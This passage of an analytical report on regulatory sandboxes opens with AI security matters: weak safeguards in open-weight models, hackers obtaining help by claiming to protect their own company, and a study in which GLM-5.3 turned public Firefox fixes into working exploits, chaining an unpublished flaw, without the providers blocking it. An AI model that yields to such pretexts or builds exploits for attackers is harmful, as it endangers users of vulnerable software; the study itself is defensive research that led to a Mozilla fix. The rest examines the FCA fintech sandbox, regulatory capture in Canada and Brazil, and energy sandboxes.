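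GLM-5.2 had even weaker safeguards. The nonprofit SaferAI gave it offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, and it refused none, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Axios reported in June that hackers on Russian-language forums had found they could get help by claiming to be protecting their own company. The article also quotes a security consultant who thought much of the AI-written malware then circulating was poor, because few criminals had the skill to use the models well.

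People also get around restricted access, for example by reselling accounts for closed models. But a developer can close a resold account once it finds it, while it cannot withdraw a model that someone has downloaded. This difference matters most where defence takes longer than repairing software, so the Hugging Face case is a poor guide to what would happen if an open model could help someone make a biological weapon.

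### When a patch shows attackers the way

Openness and early access conflict during the patch gap, the time between when a fix is published and when it reaches users' computers. Mozilla develops its Firefox browser in public, so anyone can read a security fix and work out what was wrong before users receive it. Working that out used to take scarce expertise. Anthropic showed in its own study that Mythos Preview could do much of the work, building 8 working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches.

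By autumn an open model could do something similar. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on six Firefox releases that came out between 17 September and 26 October. For each release, the model had up to 48 hours and only the information available when that version came out. It had to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking on anything.

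GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions, and each took about $1,000 of computing. Its fastest success took 12 hours. The flaw that the published fix repaired was not enough by itself, because Firefox's other protections still stopped the page from reaching the file. In the attacks on the most recent versions, the model got past those protections by also exploiting a second flaw that nobody had published. None of the companies that supplied the model, including Z.ai, blocked the work, which the researchers had described as a security exercise.

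The $1,000 does not include preparation. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work as a whole, including early tests and a realistic environment for the model to work in. They also spent about $100,000 on similar attacks against Google Chrome, which failed. Lambert notes that a real attacker would also have to lure Firefox users to the page. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

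The experiment supports both sides of the argument. It shows that an attacker with an open model can turn a defender's patch into an exploit within two days. A head start cannot prevent this, because every later patch starts a new, much shorter race between attackers and defenders. But the researchers could also use a model that anyone can obtain, and they reported the second flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in the 27 October release.

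They advise software makers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and to avoid publishing several at once if an attacker could combine them. They also want faster updates. Firefox and Chrome now release new versions every week, but that still leaves several days for a model that needs 12 to 48 hours to turn a published fix into an attack.

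## What firms and the regulator gained from the British fintech sandbox

In a regulatory sandbox, the regulator decides how long a trial lasts, and no competitor can cut it short. With Mythos Preview, Z.ai ended the defenders' head start, and the defenders could not choose when.

The first and best-studied sandbox is British. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, proposed it in November 2015. The original plan, *Regulatory sandbox*, described a "safe space" where businesses could test products without immediately facing all the usual regulatory consequences. The sandbox opened for applications in 2016 and mainly attracted fintechs, companies that use new technology in finance. By 2021 there were 73 sandboxes in 57 countries, according to *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022). Governments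 have since copied the idea for AI.

The FCA mainly wanted new products to reach the market sooner and more cheaply, so that competition would benefit consumers. Giving society time to adapt was never its main purpose. For many firms, the sandbox is a faster way to market.

### How a test works

To enter the sandbox, a firm must carry out or support financial business in the UK, have a genuinely new idea, show how consumers would benefit, be ready to test the idea, and need the sandbox to do so. If the FCA accepts the firm, a case officer helps it design the test and work out which rules apply.

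Most start-ups have no licence, so the FCA usually grants a restricted authorisation, which covers only the activities and volumes in the test plan. It can also waive a rule, give individual guidance, or promise in writing not to take enforcement action, but it has used restricted authorisation most often, according to its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017). The typical firm therefore gets a restricted licence without having any rules waived. It still has to meet the FCA's basic conditions for authorisation, which the FCA applies in proportion to the size of the test.

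Tests last about six months, and the FCA chooses safeguards for each one. One firm promised to sell customers' homes within 90 days or lend them 95% of the home's value interest-free. The FCA made it hold extra capital in case the homes did not sell. Another firm sent customers automated financial advice but told them not to act on it until a second message confirmed that a qualified adviser had checked it. Every firm needs a plan for ending its test early without harming customers. In the sandbox's first year, one firm used its plan because too few people had signed up.

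After the test, the firm reports its results to the FCA. It can then apply for full authorisation, change the product or give up. Three quarters of the firms in the first group completed their tests, and about 90% of those continued towards a wider launch. About a third significantly changed their business model first.

Until 2021 the FCA admitted firms in groups called cohorts. King's *FCA opens up regulatory sandbox* reports that the FCA then let firms apply at any time, as the Kalifa Review of UK fintech had recommended. The FCA has also set up themed cohorts. The latest, on climate scenarios, took applications until 30 November 2026 and should begin testing in early 2027.

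| Period | Applications | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven cohorts, 2016 to 2021 | 501 | 166 | 33% |
| After the cohorts, to December 2022 | 77 | 2 | 3% |
| 2023 | 51 | 4 | 8% |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 52 | 16 | 31% |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 142 | 14 | 10% |

In ten years, the FCA has accepted just over 200 of more than 820 sandbox applications, though some recent ones may still be awaiting a decision. These totals come from the FCA's *Information on number of sandbox applications received from 2021-2025* (2026), which has no separate figure for January to March 2024.

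### Easier money for start-ups

The best evidence that firms benefit is about raising money. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) uses data from 2014 to mid-2019 on 56 young firms from the first five cohorts. It excludes firms with incomplete data and large companies such as HSBC.

The FCA picks promising applicants, so simply comparing sandbox firms with firms outside it would be misleading. Cornelli and colleagues instead compared firms already in the sandbox with firms the FCA would accept later. During 2017, for example, a firm from the November 2016 cohort had already entered, while one from the July 2018 cohort had not. Apart from the choice of comparison group, the method is the one Mosk used for the firms with Mythos Preview.

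Firms raised about 15% more after entering the sandbox, or roughly $700,000 for an average-sized deal. Their chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose from 6.1% to 9.2%, an increase of about 50%. A second comparison, between 54 sandbox firms and 158 similar firms that never entered, gave almost the same results. The effect on the amount raised faded after about two years.

The 15% figure is less reliable than it looks. Firms raised nothing in most quarters, and because zero has no logarithm, Cornelli and colleagues added one to every amount before taking logs. The resulting percentage can depend on whether the amounts are in dollars or millions of dollars. The estimate for the chance of raising money avoids this problem, and other statistical methods also showed an increase in the amount raised.

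Firms also choose when to apply. A start-up might enter the sandbox just as it prepares to launch a product and look for investors. If so, some of the money it raised after entering would have come anyway. Cornelli and colleagues found no sign that firms were already raising more before they entered, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), the published version of the paper, also reports that entering the sandbox significantly improved firms' survival and patenting. The FCA's own survival figures are consistent with this but are much weaker evidence. According to its report *The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate* (2019), about two years after the first cohort, 76% of the firms that had tested were still active in the UK, against 57% of those the FCA had turned down. The FCA had tried to choose the better applicants,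 so some of that gap would exist even if the sandbox had no effect.

### Less uncertainty or an official stamp

Investors may back sandbox firms because the firms now understand the rules and are less likely to run into legal trouble. They may also treat admission as official approval. Cornelli and colleagues found signs of both. Firms whose chief executive had a background in law or finance gained less, which suggests that the case officer's help with regulation benefited the others. Young and small firms gained most, and new investors arrived, many of them American. Investors know least about a firm in these cases and would rely most on a regulator's judgement.

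The timing also suggests that investors were responding largely to the FCA's decision to admit the firm. Much of the increase came in the first two quarters after entry, while a six-month test would still have been running and investors could not yet use its results to judge how well the product worked.

Acceptance into the sandbox can mislead investors who take it as a sign that a firm is a good investment. The FCA considers how a proposal would affect consumers and the market, but not whether the firm is likely to be profitable for investors. The Mercatus Center's *The Sandbox Paradox* warns that investors and consumers may be unable to tell reliable products from those the government is unduly supporting.

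Hellmann and colleagues at Oxford doubt that the sandbox improved firms' prospects. They paired each sandbox firm with a fast-growing start-up of the same age in the same industry. The sandbox firms employed more people and raised money more often than their matches, but did not do significantly better after entering the sandbox than before. This suggests that the FCA had attracted or selected firms that were already stronger.

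The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Hellmann and colleagues had only 38 pairs of firms for the fundraising comparison. Their estimate of the change after entry is close to zero, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, so it can't rule out the three-point increase that Cornelli and colleagues found. Hellmann and colleagues also note that the two studies treat characteristics such as a firm's age differently, which may explain part of the disagreement.

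They found more benefit for firms outside the sandbox. Two to three quarters after a firm entered, other entrepreneurs founded more start-ups in the same industry, and after a year more of the existing start-ups raised money. This may be because newcomers can copy an arrangement the regulator has already accepted. For instance, the first regulated equity crowdfunding platform agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes, and later platforms could expect to do the same. But the pattern appears only in some quarters, and the FCA may have admitted firms from industries that were about to grow anyway.

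Cornelli and colleagues warn that their results do not necessarily mean sandboxes improve public welfare, since running a sandbox costs money and helping young firms raise capital is only one aim among several. They could not yet measure the effects on consumers or financial stability. Promoters tend to leave this warning out. The Global City's *When regulation enables innovation*, for example, cites the 15% and 50% figures as evidence of "a structural advantage that the UK deliberately created".

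Some customers benefited during the tests. HSBC and the start-up Pariti tested an app with automatic savings rules, and people who used the rules saved about 20% more than similar groups outside the trial. The FCA admits that it cannot measure the sandbox's effect on competition or know how the firms would have done without its help.

### What the FCA changed

Evidence that the sandbox changed regulation is harder to find. In its 2017 report, the FCA names no rule that it changed because of a test. It had set out to achieve faster launches, easier funding, more products tested and better consumer safeguards, so it was not measuring itself on regulatory learning.

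The FCA learned from the tests. Several firms sent money abroad by converting it into a digital currency and then into the destination's currency. One sent pounds to South Africa in under an hour and charged less than every competitor it checked. But the FCA found that volatile prices, uncertain transaction times and a lack of exchanges held such services back. It required many of these firms to guarantee a full refund if money went missing, which protected customers in the trial, but it did not report extending the requirement to firms outside the trial.

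The FCA also discovered that its initial requirements for becoming an insurer prevented some tests. Several start-ups wanted to try selling their own insurance to a few customers but could not meet those requirements. The FCA announced no plan to change them. It suggested that the start-ups sell policies backed by an established insurer, and it invited others in the same position to get in touch before applying.

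The 2019 evaluation offers better evidence that the regulator learned from the sandbox. By then, 52 of the 135 proposals accepted for testing used distributed ledgers, the kind of shared database behind cryptocurrencies. The FCA wrote that its work with these firms had informed its guidance on which cryptoassets fall within its rules. It published a draft of that guidance in January 2019, a little over two years after the first firms entered the sandbox.

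The FCA did not explain which test influenced which part of the guidance. It had also just finished a study of cryptoassets with the Treasury and the Bank of England, so it would probably have issued some guidance without the sandbox. Even if the tests contributed, two years is several times the five to seven months that defenders had with Mythos Preview before open models caught up. Guidance takes longer to write than a software patch, but society would need both new rules and patches to adapt to AI.

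The FCA's more recent trials are more closely tied to its rules. In February 2026 it chose four firms from 20 applicants to test stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a steady value against an ordinary currency. Financial IT's *FCA Selects 4 Firms To Test Stablecoin Innovation In Its Regulatory Sandbox* (2026) reports that the tests would help the FCA assess its proposed policy in live conditions. A trial held before the rules are final can still influence them. But the schedule was tight, because a six-month test beginning in late February would end in late August, and the FCA planned to start taking applications under its new cryptoasset regime in September.

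The FCA's *Innovation Insights* report on 2025 gives two further examples. Amplifi, which uses AI to make financial documents clearer, contributed to an FCA consultation and to its consumer research. Bourn AI, which helps small businesses borrow against unpaid invoices, gave the FCA information about using AI responsibly in lending. The regulator learned something in both cases, but it does not identify a rule that changed as a result.

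### Advice without a live test

Some of the clearest changes came from the FCA's advice services, which function as an innovation hub. Since 2014 the FCA has offered firms informal steers, which are quick opinions on how its rules would apply to a product. Steers are not binding, and firms rely on them at their own risk. The FCA's Advice Unit, which helps firms that want to automate financial advice, turned some of its steers into general guidance. Other parts of the FCA also began to use informal steers, and this change in the regulator's practice did not depend on live tests.

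This is consistent with a 2019 report by a United Nations working group and Cambridge University, which concluded that most regulatory questions raised in sandbox tests can be settled without live testing. Cornelli and colleagues quote its judgement that sandboxes are "not always the answer" for regulating fintech meant to widen access to finance. For example, an official who knows the rules can tell a firm whether it needs a licence without a six-month customer trial.

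The Australian company moneyGPS, for example, wanted to offer digital financial guidance in Britain and used Innovation Pathways, the FCA's current advice service, to ask how the rules would apply. The answer helped it refine its product and find a way into the market through a partner. Innovation Pathways accepted 31% of applicants in 2025 and the sandbox accepted 13%, which by the FCA's figures comes to about 30 applicants and about 12.

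Advice also reached more firms than the sandbox did in the early years. By April 2019 the FCA had supported 686 firms through all its services, but only 47 had completed a sandbox test. The FCA has not published what each service costs per firm, so we can't directly compare their value for money. Sandbox firms receive a case officer, a custom test plan and close supervision, which very likely cost more than a written opinion.

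A live test is still useful for questions that depend on what customers or markets do. Officials could not have worked out from the rulebook whether people would save more with the HSBC app, or how often a digital currency would lose value during a transfer. In such cases, a limited trial can reveal a problem before it affects many people.

A survey described in Deloitte's *FCA's regulatory sandbox process brings benefits and challenges to participating firms* (2018) found that firms broadly supported the sandbox but wanted the FCA to be clearer about how a test ends. Authorisation for insurance intermediaries and payments firms in the sandbox took about 60% of the usual time, although this figure excludes the weeks of help they received before applying. Such close contact between the regulator and firms also creates a risk of regulatory capture.

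### The firms that never apply

Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University in Washington, is sceptical that regulators learn much from sandboxes. *Regulatory Sandboxes* (Allen, 2025) concludes that the evidence so far suggests sandboxes benefit the firms in them, but that it does not show how they affect regulation as a whole or whether anyone else benefits from the resulting innovation.

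Allen also argues that sandboxes give regulators a skewed sample of firms. Firms whose products already comply with the rules have little reason to apply, and firms that claim the rules don't cover them would weaken that claim by applying. The regulator therefore mostly sees firms that know they have a problem and are willing to discuss it. If the most harmful products come from firms that avoid the regulator, successful tests could make the regulator too confident about the market.

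The FCA's entry conditions support the first part of this argument, since they exclude firms that do not need a sandbox. But some established companies take part, even though the FCA says large incumbents often don't need a special regulatory tool. These incumbents had made 29 applications by 2019, and they told the FCA that being in the sandbox sped up their internal decisions.

Many cryptoasset firms entered the sandbox, including some that were unsure which rules covered them. However, asking the regulator for help is a sign of willingness to comply. A crypto exchange that served British customers from abroad and considered itself outside the FCA's reach would not have entered.

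Supporters of sandboxes can reply that a regulator does not need a representative sample to spot a problem. In *Innovation Insights*, the FCA says that working with firms gives it "a sharper view of where safeguards may need to evolve". During the first year, for example, it saw banks refuse accounts to several sandbox firms, apparently without judging each on its merits. Those few cases showed that this happened, but not how often. Firms that volunteer can therefore reveal new risks, but a regulator has to look beyond them to learn how widespread or serious those risks are.

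### A trial across borders

The FCA also tried to extend the sandbox across borders. It worked with other regulators to set up the Global Financial Innovation Network, which 29 organisations formally launched in January 2019. The FCA hoped a firm could run one trial in several countries and avoid some of the cost and complexity of approaching each regulator separately.

In April 2019 the network announced the first group of firms for a cross-border pilot, with tests due to start later that year. A cross-border test has to satisfy every participating regulator, each with its own laws and priorities, while a firm in the British sandbox has to agree on a plan with only one. Even with a single regulator, only 41 of the 146 applications (28%) to the first two British cohorts had led to a test by October 2017.

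## Industry capture in the Canadian and Brazilian fintech sandboxes

A regulator that spends months helping a firm test its product may come to see the product as the firm does. Regulatory capture can involve corruption, but Allen is more concerned with this subtler form, which requires no dishonesty and which sandboxes may encourage. A long trial does little to help society adapt if the regulator learns only what the firms want it to know.

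### What would count as evidence

Five things would give outsiders reason to suspect capture:

- Firms keep their exemptions long after the planned end of the trial.
- The regulator does not publish its criteria for choosing firms.
- Nearly everything it knows about a product comes from the firms that sell it.
- It promotes the firms it has admitted.
- It rewrites its rules to suit them.

Each of these can have an innocent explanation. A regulator may extend an exemption because a permanent rule takes years to write, or relax a rule because a trial produced good evidence that it was useless, which is what a sandbox is for. Firms will be pleased whether or not they have captured the regulator, so their satisfaction isn't evidence of capture.

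How the regulator reached its decision is more revealing. Suppose a trading platform asks to store its customers' assets itself instead of paying a separate custodian. The regulator has probably acted on good evidence if an independent auditor finds the platform's storage equally safe, and the regulator publishes the findings and offers the same terms to every platform that passes the audit. Capture is more likely if the regulator accepts the platform's safety claims without checking them and exempts only that platform. It also helps to know whether the regulator ever refuses such requests.

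### Canada's crypto trading platforms

Canada's provinces and territories each regulate their own securities markets and coordinate through the Canadian Securities Administrators (CSA). The CSA opened a sandbox for businesses such as online lenders and crowdfunding sites and promised to assess them case by case. Regulators then relied heavily on sandboxes to work out how to treat platforms where people buy and hold cryptoassets.

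In *Sandbox Fictions* (2025), the legal scholar Douglas Sarro explains that platforms had a reason to apply to the sandbox because broad prohibitions in existing law already covered their business. Regulators used their ordinary powers, rather than a separate rulebook, to waive or modify rules for one firm at a time, and they attached conditions to each waiver.

Wealthsimple, an online investment company, received the first exemption for a trading platform on 7 August 2020. The exemption was temporary and covered only Bitcoin and Ether. The Canadian Securities Administrators (CSA) also said that nobody should treat it as a precedent, according to Mondaq's *Wealthsimple Digital Assets Inc. Becomes Canada's First Registered Crypto Asset Platform*. The CSA's *Former CSA Regulatory Sandbox / Crypto Asset Trading Platform Decisions* lists new decisions for the company in June 2021, June 2023 and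 December 2023, and regulators issued another in December 2025. By mid-2026, Wealthsimple had operated under individual exemptions for almost six years.

Other platforms had arrangements similar to Wealthsimple's. Sarro found that regulators kept using firm-by-firm waivers long after platforms had nominally left the sandbox, and that 19 platforms were operating under them in early 2025. The terms sometimes differed between platforms without public explanation. New Brunswick's regulator, FCNB, still listed 12 platforms with individual exemptions in its *Registered Crypto Asset Trading Platforms* in June 2026.

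Five of those 12 were "restricted dealers", a temporary status that regulators had offered in March 2021 to platforms working towards membership of the Canadian Investment Regulatory Organization (CIRO), the industry's self-regulatory body. In August 2024, the CSA ordered platforms to register with CIRO, ending what Exner, in *Evolving crypto regulatory landscape*, calls a "rather generous period". Yet in March and April 2026, regulators issued new exemptions to two platforms, Newton and Coinbase, that were still restricted dealers.

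Canada therefore clearly shows the first sign of capture, but long exemptions don't mean that the platforms escaped regulation. Each exemption carries conditions, which a regulator can tighten without new legislation. But exemptions can deprive the public of a say, because a regulator can settle the terms with the one firm that wants the exemption, whereas a general rule applies to every firm and usually goes through public consultation.

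### Acting after the damage

Sarro credits the regulators with reducing the most serious danger to customers, that a platform's managers will steal their assets or fail to safeguard them. Otherwise, he found that regulators tended to act when a risk resembled one they knew from traditional securities, or when it had already harmed consumers badly enough to draw public attention to the regulators' apparent inaction. But a sandbox is supposed to reveal unfamiliar risks while a product still has few customers.

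| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The Canadian platform QuadrigaCX collapses |
| August 2020 | Wealthsimple receives the first exemption for a trading platform |
| March 2021 | Regulators publish an interim approach for platforms |
| November 2022 | FTX, a large international platform, collapses |
| February 2023 | Regulators give unregistered platforms 30 days to accept tighter terms |
| Later in 2023 | Regulators ease their new restrictions on stablecoins |
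| August 2024 | Regulators order platforms to register with CIRO |

The dates fit Sarro's finding. The lawyers Rizvi and Rawle wrote in *Time to Talk* (April 2021) that regulators were interested partly because of high-profile failures of Canadian platforms, and that most platforms were still operating without appropriate oversight. The tighter terms of February 2023 came about three months after FTX collapsed. The law firm Dentons describes those terms as a response to the solvency and other problems that several major platforms had in 2022.

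The sandbox may still have helped. The Canadian Securities Administrators' *Crypto Platforms* explains that the terms for unregistered platforms are consistent with those for registered ones. Regulators had been writing conditions for individual platforms since 2020, so they probably had a model to use when they needed to act quickly. If so, the trials taught them how to respond to a risk, although it took a public failure to make them act.

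#### Captured or persuaded?

The regulators' treatment of stablecoins shows how hard it is to tell capture from persuasion. In February 2023, they barred platforms from offering stablecoins without their consent (Brownell, 2023, *CSA ramps up crypto crackdown with new deadline for unregistered trading platforms*). Later that year they allowed some stablecoins on temporary terms, partly in response to industry feedback. According to Blockworks' *Canada relaxes strict stablecoin rules, introduces conditions*, the issuer had to keep an appropriate reserve of assets with a qualified custodian, and both issuer and platform had to publish information about it.

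The conditions address an obvious danger, that nothing of value backs the coin, so the industry may simply have had a good argument. The regulators' conduct in 2023 and 2024 is harder to defend. Sarro reports that they tolerated stablecoin trading even though their own public statements suggested that it broke the platforms' terms. They may have lacked staff, wanted to give firms time to adjust, or given in to pressure.

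Platforms also won permission to offer staking, in which customers lock up their tokens in return for rewards, when almost no other country had clear rules on the practice. According to The Logic's *With crypto staking approvals, Canada's securities regulators mark another world first*, they got it "by asking regulators nicely". The approval alone doesn't show whether the platforms captured the regulators or persuaded them.

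There is also evidence against capture. At least one Canadian jurisdiction banned the foreign platforms KuCoin and Poloniex in 2022. Five others, including Gemini, are not registered in New Brunswick and appear on its list with dates at or just after the March 2023 deadline. But this strictness also benefits the approved platforms by removing their competitors.

Action against approved platforms is therefore better evidence of independence. VirgoCX had held an exemption since 2022, but terms imposed in January 2025 required it to wind down its regulated business, according to the Ontario Securities Commission's *Crypto Businesses*. Cassels' *Crypto Trading Platforms, Don't Sweep This Aside* (2025) reports that the Ontario regulator had also just reviewed whether restricted dealers were properly checking that crypto trading suited their customers.

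#### Who gained in Canada

Wealthsimple was the only approved platform for a year, according to The Logic's *Crypto has a reputation for being hostile to regulation*. A sandbox has to give firms some relief from regulation to be useful, but the Mercatus Center warns that this relief can become a privilege that the government grants to some firms at their rivals' expense. Most of Wealthsimple's rivals kept trading without approval, however, so it gained legal certainty and respectability more than a monopoly.

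The approved market later became more concentrated. Bitbuy bought three other approved platforms, and Coinsquare then bought Bitbuy. The cost of meeting each platform's individual terms may have encouraged these sales, but the fall in crypto prices in 2022 may have too. Customers of the approved platforms gained better protection against theft.

Allen quotes Sarro's conclusion that the Canadian experience lends "at least some weight" to the concern that sandboxes put innovators ahead of consumers. The evidence supports this limited conclusion. Regulators were slow, explained too little and did not always enforce their own terms, but the evidence does not show why they behaved that way.

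### Seven projects at Brazil's central bank

Brazil's central bank was more open about how it chose firms. A 2021 law requires any Brazilian regulator that runs a sandbox to set out its selection criteria, which rules it may suspend and for how long. The central bank assessed each project's maturity, novelty and risks, along with the applicant's technical ability and management. Its first round began in December 2021 with 52 proposals. The bank had planned for up to ten projects and could have accepted 15, but it admitted seven.

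Two of the seven, OTC and Inco, each built a platform for trading certificates that represent bank loans. Brazilian rules required firms to register these trades with an authorised body, and the two firms wanted a derogation so they could record and settle trades on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger, instead. Another small company, Himov, offered older homeowners loans secured on their homes, with no regular repayments of the sum borrowed.

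Academic critics argue that the sandbox relaxed oversight, made the central bank dependent on the industry's expertise, and favoured well-funded companies that could afford to apply. The last criticism has some support, because large companies ran three of the seven projects. Itaucard belongs to Itaú, one of Brazil's four largest financial institutions. JP Morgan is one of the world's largest banks, and Mercado Pago is the payments arm of Latin America's biggest online retailer.

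That figure is hard to interpret without the equivalent figure for the other 45 proposals. If large companies submitted a tenth of all proposals, their success rate was strikingly high, but if they submitted half, the central bank preferred smaller firms. Large companies might also have done well because the criteria rewarded technical capacity and sound management, which a regulator has good reason to want in a trial with real customers.

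The critics also worry that sandboxes make markets more concentrated. The four largest institutions held 58.4% of Brazilian credit in 2021 and 57.8% in 2023, so concentration fell slightly while the sandbox was running. But the sandbox's seven small trials could hardly have changed national lending, so the decline doesn't show whether sandboxes increase concentration.

The committee that ran the sandbox published notes of its meetings, and 28 of them show how officials reasoned. They debated whether firms needed regulatory relief at all and discussed the risk of giving participants an unfair advantage. They excluded some projects because these needed legal changes that the central bank had no power to make. Participants had to tell customers that their products were experimental and that the central bank had not approved them. The bank did not promise participants a permanent licence, and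 it could limit a project that became too risky.

A captured regulator would probably have issued fewer refusals and warnings. But the published notes contain only what officials were willing to put on record, and firms may influence a regulator without anyone in the meeting noticing. The clearest sign of possible capture is the length of the trials. The first round was a one-year trial due to end in December 2022, but the central bank let some projects continue until December 2024. The extra time may have produced better evidence, but it also gave the chosen firms two more years on special terms.

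### How a regulator comes to share a firm's view

Allen calls the subtler form of the problem cognitive capture. It arises because the firm understands its product better than the regulator does. If the regulator gets most of its information from the firm and does not consult independent researchers or consumer groups, it may gradually adopt the industry's assumptions about what matters. For example, a company that sells loan-approval software will have plenty of data on how quickly it serves customers, but it may have no reason to study the people it wrongly turns away.

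Complicated technology makes this worse because officials who lack technical expertise can't judge what firms tell them. Allen therefore thinks regulators need to hire or train their own specialists. The Brazilian central bank had some protection because its committee drew on several departments and asked the bank's lawyers for their opinion.

Allen argues that a sandbox intensifies cognitive capture because the regulator also sponsors the firm. The regulator chose the firm from the applicants, helped it design the test and is partly responsible for the test's success. If the product fails, the regulator's judgement looks poor too. Officials who should act for the public may therefore become a "cheerleader" for the firm, in the words of the Irish legal scholar Deirdre Ahern, whom Allen cites.

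Sponsorship may also discourage regulators from sharing what they learn, because each wants its own firms to succeed. Allen points out that poor communication between regulators contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. She is pessimistic about the Global Financial Innovation Network's attempt at cross-border trials. Of 38 applications to the first full round, which opened in 2020, nine passed the assessment and only two led to a live test. But rivalry between regulators may not explain the low numbers, since satisfying several regulators at once is hard anyway.

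The Canadian evidence fits Allen's account only in part. Sarro found that regulators noticed the risks that resembled those of traditional finance and missed others. If they had absorbed the crypto industry's view, they would presumably have treated its products as new and unlike ordinary securities. Their approach looks more like a habit from securities regulation than a view acquired from crypto firms. Their tolerance of stablecoin trading, however, fits cognitive capture better.

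### How often capture happens

The available evidence doesn't show how often industry captures sandboxes because, as Allen notes, research on them has mostly measured participants' funding and patents. Canada and Brazil are also a small share of the countries with fintech sandboxes, and they weren't chosen at random. The Canadian case involves crypto trading, which has an unusual record of fraud and collapse, so its problems may be worse than those in a sandbox that tests budgeting apps.

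The case studies can support the narrower claims that temporary exemptions can last for years, that regulators can vary the terms without explaining why, and that large companies can win places in a scheme meant to increase competition. All of this can happen without corruption. With good records, researchers could check how common each problem is. It would be useful for them to compare the planned and actual end dates of every exemption, and to record who supplied the evidence for extending it. Much of the date comparison would be easy in Canada, because regulators there publish their decisions with dates.

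### Keeping regulators close to firms but independent

Supporters of sandboxes see close contact as the main benefit. CIPL (2025), a think tank funded by its member companies, calls a sandbox a process of "collaborative compliance", in which regulators and firms together design practical ways to meet legal requirements. A critic could describe capture in almost the same words. But Ahern, who also supplied the "cheerleader" warning, makes a strong argument for contact in *Regulatory Lag, Regulatory Friction and Regulatory Transition as FinTech Disenablers* (2021): regulators who have no first-hand knowledge of a new technology may regulate it badly.

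Allen replies that an innovation hub can provide this contact without giving anyone special terms. But its officials would still hear mainly from industry, so a hub needs independent sources of information as much as a sandbox does.

Published admission criteria make favouritism easier to spot. According to ANZSOG, a school of government for Australia and New Zealand, some sandboxes automatically admit any firm that meets the criteria. Because the regulator does not choose the firms, their success does not reflect on its judgement, but it also cannot pick the trials it would learn most from.

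CIRO now has its own sandbox, InnovateSafe. CIRO publishes the eligibility criteria and limits how long a trial can last. Firms may not present their participation as official approval or use it in their marketing, and a successful trial does not guarantee them an exemption afterwards. On paper, these rules address promotion and lingering exemptions, though CIRO could still grant a firm further relief when its trial ends.

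Fixed end dates are common elsewhere too. The FCA's promise not to take enforcement action against a firm in its sandbox covers only the test period. But regulators replaced Wealthsimple's first exemption and extended Brazil's first round, even though both had time limits. An end date would work better if the regulator had to give public reasons for each extension and name a date by which a general rule would replace the waiver.

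Sarro also suggests changing the aim of sandboxes. A sandbox meant to promote innovation gives officials a reason to want its firms to succeed. He would instead have regulators use sandboxes to test new ways of achieving the ordinary goals of regulation, such as protecting consumers. A trial that showed a product to be unsafe would then count as a success for the regulator, even if the firm had to close.

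Outside evaluators could check the regulator's conclusions if they had data on complaints, firms that dropped out and applicants that never got in, as well as the successful firms' reports. In Brazil, the sizes of the companies behind the 45 other proposals would show whether the central bank had favoured large firms.

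## Energy sandboxes in the Netherlands and Great Britain

Companies run most of the trials in financial sandboxes. In the Dutch energy sandbox, only residents' groups could apply, and most of those accepted could run trials for up to ten years. The British energy sandbox was open to every kind of organisation, and its trials lasted about two years. Evaluations of both schemes offer some evidence on whether regulators learn more from longer trials and whether regulatory capture is less of a danger when the participants are residents' groups.

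### Rules written for large utilities

Electricity law in both countries is designed for large power stations and customers who only buy electricity. A regulated monopoly runs the local network, and separate licensed companies sell the power. These rules exist mostly to protect customers, but they make it hard for neighbours to share a solar roof, store the surplus in a common battery and sell it to one another.

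Article 95a of the Dutch Electricity Act 1998 requires anyone who supplies electricity to households to have a licence, and to show that the supply will be reliable, the prices reasonable and the company financially and technically sound. Small local groups can't realistically meet these conditions, so a 2015 decree automatically gave a supply licence to every group in the trial. The decree also let groups do some of the work that Article 16 reserves for network operators, as the official evaluation of the scheme, *Evaluatie Experimenten decentrale duurzame elektriciteitsopwekking* (van der Heijden, Nakken and colleagues, 2021), explains.

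The Schoonschip neighbourhood in Amsterdam, with 46 floating homes, used both exemptions. Its residents' association owns the local grid, which has a single connection to the public network. Batteries and heat stores even out demand, so the association needs only a smaller, cheaper connection. According to *Participatory Experimentation with Energy Law* (van der Waal, Das and van der Schoor, 2020), the association planned to pay about €225 a year per home in network charges, while an ordinary household paid about €230. The difference is small, but the floating homes run entirely on electricity and would otherwise have needed more capacity than most homes.

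The results of such trials are supposed to inform future regulation, according to *Regulatory Experimentation in Energy*, a comparison of Dutch, British and Italian experiments. The Dutch and British schemes both had the most trouble with this step.

### Ten years for Dutch residents' groups

The Dutch decree took effect in April 2015 and allowed two kinds of project. In a project grid, such as Schoonschip, up to 500 customers share one connection and the residents' group runs the local network. In a large experiment, the group supplies up to 10,000 customers, who keep their ordinary connections, and the regional operator still runs the network.

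Only energy cooperatives and owners' associations could apply for an exemption. RVO, the government's enterprise agency, decided who got one, and ACM, the consumer and competition regulator, checked how each group calculated its charges. Most exemptions lasted up to ten years, though one ran for 20.

The government could have approved 80 projects over four years, but it received only 20 applications. It refused three, and three groups gave up their exemptions before using them, which left 14. Only five of the 14 were running in June 2021, when the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat reported these figures to parliament in *Stimulering duurzame energieproductie* (2021). All five were project grids, so no large experiment had started in six years.

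A later review, RVO's *Tussentijdse evaluatie Besluit experimenten decentrale duurzame elektriciteitsopwekking* (2025), found ten projects in operation. It counted 19 exemptions in total, while van der Waal and colleagues counted 18. The difference is probably due to how each treated withdrawn projects.

Some of the slowness had ordinary causes. Several groups applied before their homes were built, and some first had to set up an association to hold the exemption. But many projects also struggled with problems the decree did nothing to solve.

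### What held the projects back

Van der Waal and colleagues studied four early projects through documents and interviews with residents, developers, network operators and officials. They found that the decree gave groups new legal powers but little help in using them. The decree waived parts of a single act, and every other law still applied.

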